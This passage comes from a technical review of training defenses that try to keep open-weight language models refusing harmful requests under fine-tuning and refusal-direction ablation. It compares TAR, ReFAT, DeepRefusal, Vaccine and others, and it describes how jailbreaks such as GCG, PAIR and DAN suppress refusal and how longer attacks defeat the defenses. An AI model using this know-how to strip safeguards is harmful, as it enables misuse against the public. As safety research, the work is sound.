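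The 500-step plateau is a real improvement over defenses that a single update can undo. Still, it describes particular attacks, and the gradual schedule was designed to avoid the instability that seems to produce it. Learning rate matters too. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, and its hazardous accuracy rose by only two points, but their learning rate was a tenth of the one that Qi and colleagues used. (Economics is also further from biosecurity than harmless biology is.)

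### Separation in TAR and SEAM models

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how TAR affects the arrangement of harmful and harmless prompts. It compares an ordinary chat model with versions defended by TAR and by SEAM.

SEAM makes a harmful attack damage the model's general abilities. Let $\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}$ and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{benign}}$ be the gradients of the loss on harmful answers and on harmless text. SEAM minimizes their cosine similarity,

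$$\frac{\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{\text{benign}}}{\|\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_{\text{benign}}\|}.$$

A small attack step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}$, which changes the loss on harmless data by about $-\eta\,\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{\text{benign}}$. If the gradients point in opposite directions, this loss rises, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse on the harmless data. SEAM adds a term that raises the loss on harmful answers and another that trains the model to refuse.

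Kuo and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in each model, generated 128 tokens for harmful and harmless prompts, and plotted the last token's activation in two dimensions. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts looked most clearly separated in the TAR model, less so in the SEAM model and least in the base model. They also attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct versions of all three, both by ablation and by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used 20 passes over 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

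| Model | Separation in the plots | Direction ablation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Least clear | 99.0% | 76.6% |
| SEAM | Intermediate | 98.0% | 73.4% |
| TAR | Clearest | 83.0% | 50.4% |

The order is the same in every column. Kuo and colleagues take this as support for the intuition that a strong safeguard has to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, but three models are far too few to establish a link. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six, and SEAM differs so little from the base model here that the pattern depends almost entirely on TAR. The researchers fine-tuned three more defended models, and plotting those would have doubled the sample.

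Kuo and colleagues judged separation by eye, without computing a score such as AUROC. They also describe layer 15, the layer they plotted, as the last layer. That is true of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not of the 8-billion-parameter one in the table, so the plots and the fine-tuning results may come from different models.

The timing of the measurement matters more, because after 128 tokens the activations reflect what the model has written as well as what the user asked. The plots may therefore partly reflect the style of a refusal. The representation noising probes had the same problem. TAR refused more often after ablation, so its plot would show clearer separation even if separation contributed nothing to the refusals. A similar plot for the undefended 1-billion-parameter model only partly fits this reading. All the harmful prompts that stayed apart from the harmless ones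 led to refusals, but so did several that moved in among the harmless ones.

Here clearer separation accompanies resistance, whereas Skin-Deep's fragility score rises with separation. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the score is computed on prompts, before the model has written anything, and discounts separation along the refusal direction. Comparing them would require computing the score for the TAR, SEAM and base models before the attack.

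### What made TAR resistant

TAR deliberately makes a large change to activations and also trains against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues tested each part without the other. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

| Version | Before attack | Average after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
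| Both (TAR) | 28.1% | 35.2% |

With random mapping, the model appeared to lack the knowledge before the attack, but the attack restored most of it. Adding random mapping to the simulated attacks improved the post-attack result by only 0.3 points. Nearly all of TAR's resistance to fine-tuning therefore comes from the simulated attacks, not from redirecting activations.

The resistance also depended closely on which attacks were simulated in training. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 to as many as 64 steps produced a longer plateau. An early version of TAR failed against attackers who trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, with accuracy ending at 58.7%. Including short attacks of this kind in training lowered that figure to 29.7%. Kuo and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own defense, which simulates direction ablation during training. It reduced the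 success rate of ablation from 99.0% to 65.0% but left that of fine-tuning at about 77%.

Geometry could still play a part, because training against simulated attacks also changes activations, and those changes might be how it works. Comparing the two versions that ended near 35% would help test this, since only one of them went through random mapping. If harmful and harmless text were arranged very differently in the two models, that arrangement would be unlikely to explain why they resist equally well.

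Much of TAR's resistance may instead come from attacks that wreck the model. In the same table, with simulated attacks only, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 47.3% before the attacks to 35.5% after them, even though most attackers were training on hazardous biology. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that whenever TAR kept hazardous accuracy low, the attacked model did badly on ordinary questions too. The exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues saw in the first steps also fit this explanation.

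## Refusal-feature adversarial training and the spread of refusal over directions

TAR gets most of its resistance from training against simulated fine-tuning attacks, which take a lot of compute. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) instead trains against direction ablation, which takes much less. During training, it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful prompts and teaches the model to refuse anyway. If this works, refusal no longer depends on a single direction that an attacker can delete.

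ReFAT defends against attacks that alter prompts or activations, not weights. Its evaluation did not include fine-tuning the defended models on harmful data, so the results do not show whether refusal would survive that. But the separability account concerns activations for harmful prompts, and ReFAT intervenes on these, whereas representation noising and circuit breakers mainly target harmful answers.

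### What jailbreak prompts do to the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024). They suspected that very different jailbreak prompts work the same way inside the model. They tested this by running four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. GCG appends a string of tokens found by gradient search, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates written by people.

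For each successful jailbreak, the researchers measured how it shifted the activation of the last token in the user's message. At all but the earliest layers, the average shift pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would explain, making the activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones.

While the model processed a jailbreak prompt, they then reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its average value on plain harmful requests. This made all four attacks largely ineffective. Under the intervention, Llama's score on the MT-Bench conversation test, which measures general ability, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07. A model that refused everything would have scored much worse. This matters because a strong enough refusal signal can make a model refuse anything, as in the yoga example, and would then stop any jailbreak regardless of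 how the jailbreak worked.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a harmfulness direction, measured at the last token of the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, measured at the template tokens that follow it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a role-playing jailbreak called DAN suppressed only the refusal direction, PAIR suppressed only the harmfulness direction, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both. Yu and colleagues took their activations from the end of the user's message, so their refusal direction may partly be *HARC*'s harmfulness direction.

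### Training a model to refuse without the direction

ReFAT repeats the following steps:

1. Every four training steps, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the current model and compute a refusal direction for each layer.
2. With probability $p = 0.5$, remove these directions from the activations on harmful prompts, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts and to answer the harmless ones.

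Let $x_h$ be a harmful prompt with refusal $y_r$, and $x_b$ a harmless prompt with helpful answer $y_a$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}\log P(y_r \mid x_h;\ \text{ablated}) \;-\; (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\log P(y_r \mid x_h) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\log P(y_a \mid x_b).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is ablated, and the second trains ordinary refusal. The third term keeps the model useful. The ablation happens only during training.

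Recomputing the direction should make it harder for training to just move the refusal signal to a new direction. The average activations on harmful and harmless prompts would begin to differ along the new direction, and the next computation would find it and remove it.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. They compared the direction with 99 random ones and found that, when taken from the last few layers, it was among the most damaging. This is a weak test because Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction. Even the closest of 99 would probably reach only about 0.04. The result shows that the refusal direction matters, but a gradient search might find a direction that does far more damage.

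### Results under ablation

The researchers trained each model on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 safe requests that sound dangerous. They then attacked it with 400 harmful requests. Their ablation attack sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero, because in Llama-3-8B that average is not close to zero. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses under this attack.

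| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 44.6 | not tested |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Continuous adversarial training | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

The three rows above ReFAT are other forms of adversarial training. R2D2 trains on jailbreak prompts that it keeps improving, latent adversarial training perturbs activations inside the model, and continuous adversarial training perturbs the input embeddings.

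ReFAT was clearly the best defense against ablation. On Llama, it reduced the rate of harmful responses to 10.4%, the same as the original model's rate with no attack. Ordinary refusal training serves as a control because it uses the same data and leaves out only the ablation during training. It barely lowered the rate on Llama, so nearly all of ReFAT's improvement there came from training with the direction removed. On Gemma, however, ordinary refusal training accounted for 49 points of ReFAT's 74-point reduction.

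ReFAT also protected against jailbreak prompts, though its training included none. GCG's success rate fell from 27.1% to 13.3% on Llama and from 61.4% to 11.6% on Gemma. General ability hardly changed, and Llama still answered about 97% of safe requests that sound dangerous.

Some GCG prompts still worked against the defended Llama, often by pushing it to answer in another language, such as Italian, or in very colloquial English. The researchers suggest that the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform in language and style. If so, the model learned to refuse without the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in standard English, but refusal in another language or style may depend on a somewhat different direction.

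### DeepRefusal and the choice of direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a successor called DeepRefusal. It selects one refusal direction before training, by testing which candidate best controls refusal, and keeps it fixed. Training then ablates this direction at random places in the model. For the activation $\mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, it uses

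$$\mathbf{x}'_{\ell,t} = \mathbf{x}_{\ell,t} - Q_\ell M_{\ell,t}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}),$$

where $Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. On average, a quarter of the activations lose their component along the direction. The model also practices refusing after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, since an attacker can write the start of the answer for it.

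DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of attacks that ablate a model's own refusal direction from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B, from 78.9% to zero on Gemma-7B, and from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers also tried several other ways of constructing the direction, and none of the resulting attacks succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. However, the defended Llama-3-8B refused 29% of harmless requests chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, and its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

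One comparison in this paper raises a doubt about ReFAT. Xie and colleagues trained a version of DeepRefusal that recomputed the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Ablation succeeded against this version 75.8% of the time, whereas Yu and colleagues had measured 10.4% for ReFAT on the same base model. Xie and colleagues report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often did not control refusal properly.

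A difference between the two attacks may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues' attack uses a separate direction for each layer, much as ReFAT does in training, so it resembles the attacks the model was trained against. Xie and colleagues' attack applies one carefully selected direction to the whole model. DeepRefusal is also very sensitive to its settings, so a small difference in training could produce a large difference in results. With an ablation probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 73.5% of the time.

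### Fine-tuning remains untested

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test that fine-tunes a ReFAT or DeepRefusal model on harmful data. Xie and colleagues state that their paper does not cover such attacks. This is a significant gap, because anyone who can ablate a direction in an open model can usually fine-tune the model too.

Related defenses have held up poorly against fine-tuning. HARC trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to become active together, so that a jailbreak cannot easily suppress just one. It reduced the average success of jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.7, but it collapsed within about 160 harmful fine-tuning examples. Chua and colleagues attribute the collapse to the low-dimensional change that the method makes. Kuo and colleagues' defense, which also simulates ablation during training, made ablation less successful but left fine-tuning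 attacks about as successful as before. Latent adversarial training did not withstand Che and colleagues' short fine-tuning attacks either.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that resistance to ablation carries over. Suppose a model refuses when the score $s = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ is high, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation on a harmful prompt and $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights that read it. Let both vectors be (2, 0, 0, 0) in a concentrated model and (1, 1, 1, 1) in a spread-out model, so that the score is 4 in either case.

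- Ablating the first direction reduces the score to 0 in the concentrated model but only to 3 in the spread-out one.
- A gradient step that lowers the score changes $\mathbf{w}$ by $-\eta\mathbf{x}$, and so changes the score by $-\eta\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, it falls to 3.6 in both models.

An attacker using ablation has to find and remove each direction, while fine-tuning weakens all of them at once. Real models are not linear, and fine-tuning also changes their activations, so this example shows only that spreading refusal over several directions does not necessarily help against fine-tuning.

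### Counting the directions

It is also unclear whether ReFAT spreads refusal over more directions. One test is to keep removing directions until refusal fails. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After removing a direction, they ran new prompts through the altered model, found the next direction that best suppressed refusal, and removed it too, up to 20 times. They counted how many removals it took for refusal of harmful prompts to fall clearly below 30%.

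| Model | Harmful prompts refused before attack | Harmless prompts refused before attack | Directions to remove | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4 | 99.2% |
| ReFAT, one pass | 100% | 23.8% | 9 | 99.3% |
| ReFAT, three passes | 100% | 21.2% | 12 | 99.2% |
| Mean matching with distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 11 | 99.2% |

So ReFAT doubled or tripled the number of directions. It also made the model refuse over a fifth of harmless prompts, and a model that leans toward refusal may simply need more damage before it stops. (The originals and ReFAT models of Yu and colleagues did not differ in this way, but those were larger and used LoRA, whereas this experiment trained all the weights.)

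Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts equally well in all four models (last column), although the models' resistance to ablation differed by a factor of three. For the separability account, this means that separation measured by a probe is a poor indicator of how many directions refusal depends on.

Mean matching, the researchers' own defense, penalizes the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which is the length of the refusal direction before scaling. Distillation keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. The defense seemed to work almost as well as ReFAT, with far fewer unnecessary refusals, when the search for directions skipped the last fifth of the layers, as in earlier work. When Merchan and colleagues included those layers, the defended model failed after 3 removals, while the original model lasted through all 20. The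 defense had apparently moved refusal into the layers that the attack had not searched. The number of directions counted can therefore depend heavily on the search procedure.

ReFAT did better against a stronger attack, which used gradients to find the most damaging set of directions. With 16 directions removed, the ReFAT model still refused 75.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 26.8% for the original. It also refused 26.4% of harmless ones.

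A further experiment makes it harder to credit the ablation step. The researchers trained four matched models, one for each combination of with or without ReFAT's ablation and with or without distillation, and removed one direction from each.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused after removing one direction | Harmless prompts refused before attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the responses | 98.0% | 15.6% |
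| With ablation | 87.8% | 27.2% |
| With distillation | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| With both | 77.6% | 1.6% |

Ablation helped only when combined with distillation, and the model that combined them lost nearly four points on MMLU. Each result comes from a single training run, so the pattern may not replicate.

### Effective rank and stable rank

Another approach is to measure the spread directly. Researchers stack many difference vectors into a matrix and calculate its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Let $q_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ be the share belonging to direction $i$. Two common summaries are

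$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2} = \frac{1}{\max_i q_i}.$$

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank and the stable rank are both 4. If one direction has 95% and another has 5%, the effective rank is 1.22 and the stable rank is 1.05.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how refusal is spread over directions. They expected latent adversarial training to disperse refusal because it perturbs activations during training. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, using activation differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in 100 pairs, and ablated each version's own refusal direction.

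| Training | Largest share | Second share | Refusal after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in two directions, which together hold about 74% of the variance, although it was expected to spread refusal out. The model trained with perturbed embeddings had the least concentrated refusal and resisted ablation best. This fits the idea that spreading refusal over more directions protects against ablation, but three models are too few to establish it. The confidence intervals for the original model and the model given latent adversarial training also overlap, so only the advantage of perturbed embeddings is clear.

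Ablating the refusal direction from the concentrated model reduced refusal in all three models more than ablating the directions from the other two did. Abbas and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training produces a more precise representation of refusal, which is then easier to target.

### R2D2: robustness without more dimensions

R2D2 offers a chance to watch refusal form during adversarial training. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 for 500 steps. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 jailbreak prompts and improves eight of them at each step with GCG. It then minimizes

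$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R2D2}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}},$$

where the terms train ordinary conversation, lower the probability of harmful answers, and raise the probability of a refusal. A comparison model trained only on ordinary conversations.

The researchers tested both models with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and at some steps they also generated new prompts against the R2D2 model.

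| Training step | R2D2: fixed attacks | R2D2: new GCG attacks | R2D2: safe prompts refused | Comparison: fixed attacks | Comparison: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

At step 50, R2D2 stopped every attack by refusing everything, including all 60 ordinary requests in a separate test. As it began answering safe prompts again, attacks started to work. By the end, new GCG prompts succeeded about as often against R2D2 as the fixed prompts did against the comparison model.

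The effective rank stayed near 1.24 throughout in both models, so R2D2 did not become robust by spreading refusal over more dimensions. The amount of movement did not explain robustness either, since by step 500 the main directions had rotated by up to 43 degrees in the R2D2 model and up to 53 degrees in the comparison model, which was less robust to the fixed attacks.

Lan and colleagues average over prompts before computing the effective rank, so their matrix contains one difference vector for each layer and token position. If half of the harmful prompts shift the activation by (3, 1) and the other half by (3, −1), the average shift is (3, 0), which hides the variation along the second axis. An effective rank of 1.24 therefore shows that the average difference is similar across layers and positions, but different prompts could still use different directions. The angles are also hard to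 interpret, because they describe the three largest directions and the largest alone holds at least 95% of the total. The biggest rotation may be in a direction that holds at most 5%.

The location changed more. At each stage of training, the researchers looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without disrupting answers to safe prompts. In R2D2, it was in layer 23 or 24 through step 100 and in layer 0 from step 250 on. At step 500, removing three directions from that layer raised refusal of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8% and cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25% to zero. Removing refusal directions normally has the opposite effect. Perhaps damaging such an early layer makes the input hard for the model to process, and R2D2 has trained the model to refuse unclear inputs.

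### Varied openings for refusals

Refusal may be so concentrated because most refusals begin in the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, develops this idea for the first word of the answer. Let $\mathbf{u}_k$ be the output vector that the model compares with its last activation to score token $k$, and let $p_k$ be the probability it gives that token. If the training answer begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last activation is

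$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,\ell = \sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{u}_k - \mathbf{u}_r.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation toward $\mathbf{u}_r$. If every refusal starts with "I", as in "I'm sorry", training pushes the activation for every harmful prompt toward the same vector.

Labunets shows that the stable rank of the target tokens is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they use 16 openings five times each. The model's predictions and its other layers determine how much of this variety reaches the activations. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings raised the stable rank of the gradients, and this rank roughly doubled as the gradients passed back from layer 15 to layer 7.

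To test whether this affects robustness, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Each run stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost less of their refusal when Labunets removed the refusal direction. This is the most direct evidence here that spreading refusal over more directions protects against ablation, because the experiment varied only the refusal texts. Still, it covers one small model and ablation of one direction, and Labunets writes that varied openings alone are unlikely to be a complete defense.

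Stable rank can also rise without refusal using any new directions. Labunets measures each harmful activation relative to the harmless average. Suppose the harmful cluster lies at a distance $D$ from that average, with a total variance $S^2$ spread thinly over many dimensions. Then the stable rank is approximately

$$1 + \frac{S^2}{D^2}.$$

With $S^2 = 9$ and $D = 3$, the stable rank is 2. If the clusters move closer together, so that $D = 1.5$, it rises to 5. A higher stable rank may therefore partly reflect weaker separation.

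The released checkpoints of the same model give another reason for caution. The model was much less vulnerable to ablation after supervised training than after the later preference and reinforcement training. Its stable rank was largely the same at these checkpoints, so something other than stable rank must have made the difference.

### A tension with the fragility score

ReFAT and Skin-Deep's fragility score seem to favor opposite geometries. A model that refuses without the refusal direction presumably has to separate harmful and harmless prompts along other directions, and the score counts that kind of separation as fragility. Neither paper discusses the other, so this tension is an inference from how the two methods work.

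Suppose the last layer separates the prompts by $d = 3$. If ReFAT leaves this separation unchanged but lowers its cosine with the refusal direction from 0.5 to 0.2, the layer's contribution to the score rises from 1.5 to 2.4. The model would then score as more fragile because it had learned not to rely on one direction.

The conflict may be only apparent. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages, and training changes both. If ReFAT moves the separation elsewhere, the newly computed refusal direction may move with it, so the cosine need not fall. The two methods also concern different attacks. As in the example with four directions, a ReFAT model could keep refusing after one direction is removed but stop refusing after a few fine-tuning steps.

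Yu and colleagues' experiment includes the two models needed to settle this, since ordinary refusal training differs from ReFAT only in the ablation. One would compute each model's fragility score, then fine-tune both on small harmful datasets in several random orders. If the ReFAT model had the higher score but lost refusal more slowly, the score would have predicted the effect in the wrong direction. If it lost refusal faster, protecting a model against ablation might make it more vulnerable to fine-tuning.

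## Vaccine and five other defenses when the attacker keeps training

Like ReFAT, Vaccine disturbs a model's activations while training it to refuse. ReFAT removes one known direction, whereas Vaccine searches at each training step for the disturbance that does the most damage. Its developers designed it to resist harmful fine-tuning, so there are results for such attacks. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked Vaccine and five other defenses with far more harmful training than most of the original tests used.

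### Training refusal to survive drift

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) started by giving Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuning it on movie-review classification mixed with harmful examples. They measured how far its activations on the safety data had moved, a distance they call *harmful embedding drift*. More harmful data led to more drift and more harmful answers. They suspect that the drifted activations no longer carry the right information, which breaks refusal.

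This resembles the invented example in the first section, where every score shifted but the threshold did not. Vaccine prepares a model for such shifts by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \boldsymbol{\epsilon}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts when a vector $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\ell$ shifts the activations at each layer $\ell$. The limit $\rho$ applies to all layers together. Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first computes the gradient $\mathbf{g}_\ell$ of the loss with respect to each layer's activations and sets

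$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\ell = \rho\,\frac{\mathbf{g}_\ell}{\|(\mathbf{g}_1,\dots,\mathbf{g}_L)\|}.$$

The second pass adds these shifts and trains the weights to give the safe answer despite them. In a model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the joint length is 5, so $\rho = 2$ produces shifts of 1.2 and 1.6, with the larger shift going to the more sensitive layer. Vaccine is meant to keep the model refusing when its activations move, and nothing in the loss pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart.

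The first results were modest. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 42.8% of unseen harmful prompts, compared with 52.6% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful data, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%. The Vaccine model already gave harmful answers about 44% of the time before any fine-tuning.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that disturbing every layer protects a model less well than disturbing only the earlier ones. After an attack, Llama-2-7B gave 14.6% harmful answers when activations were shifted in roughly the first 20 of its 32 layers, compared with 23.8% when they were shifted in all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers. Their method, T-Vaccine, therefore samples eight layers at a time, choosing layers with larger harmful gradients more often,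 and freezes the rest. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the share of harmful answers was 15.0% with T-Vaccine, 19.2% with TAR, 23.8% with Vaccine and 26.6% with RepNoise. When 40% was harmful, T-Vaccine still did best, but its share rose to 48.3%.

The advantage of the early layers agrees with the freezing experiments on RepNoise. However, T-Vaccine changes which layers learn as well as which ones it disturbs, so either could explain the gain. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Vaccine scored 48.2% in its original paper but 23.8% here, with the same model, task and share of harmful data.

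### Five other ways to anticipate an attack

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* that fine-tuning attacks break some refusals more easily than others. They ran a trial attack and recorded which safety examples the model began to answer harmfully. Many of the same examples failed across different tasks and amounts of harmful data. Their defense, VAA, divides the safety data into vulnerable and invulnerable examples and trains more often on whichever group is doing worse. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a small worst-case change to its weights. Removing the grouping raised the rate of harmful answers after an attack from 20.0% to 26.4%.

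Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use worst-case weight changes to make a model forget hazardous biology. They combine an unlearning loss $\ell_f$, which is low when the model has forgotten, with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding flat regions of a loss. For a small radius $\rho$,

$$\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|,$$

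so their SAM-unlearning penalizes a steep loss around the released weights. Booster, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, introduced, does something similar for harmful answers. It simulates one training step of length $\alpha$ on harmful data and penalizes the resulting fall in the harmful loss $h$:

$$h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right) \approx \alpha\,\|\nabla h(\theta)\|.$$

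Both methods thus flatten a loss locally, and local flatness is also the explanation that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later favored for RepNoise's resistance.

CTRAP and SDD let the attacker make progress but try to ruin the model in the process. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, simulate one harmful step, as Booster does, and train the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with the word "error" over and over. (They report that the loss for predicting "error" rises during a harmful attack. By their own definition it should fall as the model collapses, so the plot may show a different loss.)

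*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needs no simulated attack. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, such as a biography of J.K. Rowling in reply to a question about cyberbullying. An attacker has to train the model away from these fluent answers, which is supposed to damage its general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after an attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while harmless fine-tuning raised it slightly. It is less clear why losing fluent answers to harmful prompts should ruin answers to ordinary ones. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen under some conditions.

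The original papers for most of these defenses already show that protection weakens as the attack grows. For each defense, the table compares a smaller and a larger attack from one experiment. The figures for Vaccine come from the Booster paper.

| Defense | What grew | Smaller attack | Larger attack | Larger attack without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 500 to 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 4.5% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
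| Booster | 500 to 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 3.8% | 50.9% | 75.3% |
| VAA | 1 to 5 passes, 10% harmful data | 14.6% | 20.0% | 32.9% |
| CTRAP | 100 to 500 harmful examples | 2.7% | 11.3% | 65.5% |
| SAM-unlearning | 20 to 60 hazardous examples | 30% | 55% | 63% |
| SDD | 10 to 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |

The SAM-unlearning row gives accuracy on biosecurity questions, and its last entry is for the same unlearning method without SAM. The other rows give rates of harmful answers. SDD is the exception, and its developers report that it also held up against much larger attacks.

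### Four templates with a limited attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that this weakening follows from how the defenses work. They sort fifteen defenses by strategy and by the form of their training loss. *Anchoring* defenses try to keep the model from learning harmful behavior, and *self-destruction* defenses try to make the model useless if it does learn it. The losses reduce to four templates, though one method, KT-IPA, combines two. Each template builds on ordinary training for safety and capability.

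| Template | Distinctive term in the loss | Tested for longer | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | T-Vaccine |
| T2, information removal | $-\beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | None | RepNoise |
| T3, look-ahead | $\lambda R(\theta')$ | Booster, CTRAP | TAR |
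| T4, coupling | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SDD | SEAM |

In T1, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\Delta$ is a bounded set of changes to the weights or activations. T2 raises the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ and uses $R_{\text{purge}}$ to remove useful structure from harmful activations. T3 applies a penalty $R$ to the weights $\theta'$ that a simulated attack produces. T4 links progress on harmful data to damage on harmless data.

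All four templates assume a limited attacker. The limit is the size of $\Delta$, the length of the simulated attack, or the activations and couplings that exist when the defender finishes training. Nothing enforces the protection after release. Suppose the harmful loss has a slope of 0.1 within a distance of 1 from the released weights and a slope of 1 beyond it. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 100 steps to cross the first region, and the loss falls by only 0.1. The next ten steps lower it by 1. A test that stops after 90 steps would miss this drop and overrate the defense.

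The argument makes eventual failure plausible but doesn't establish when it will happen, because protection can extend beyond the attack the defender simulated. TAR trained against 64-step attacks and held for about 500 steps.

### Three passes over 9,000 harmful examples

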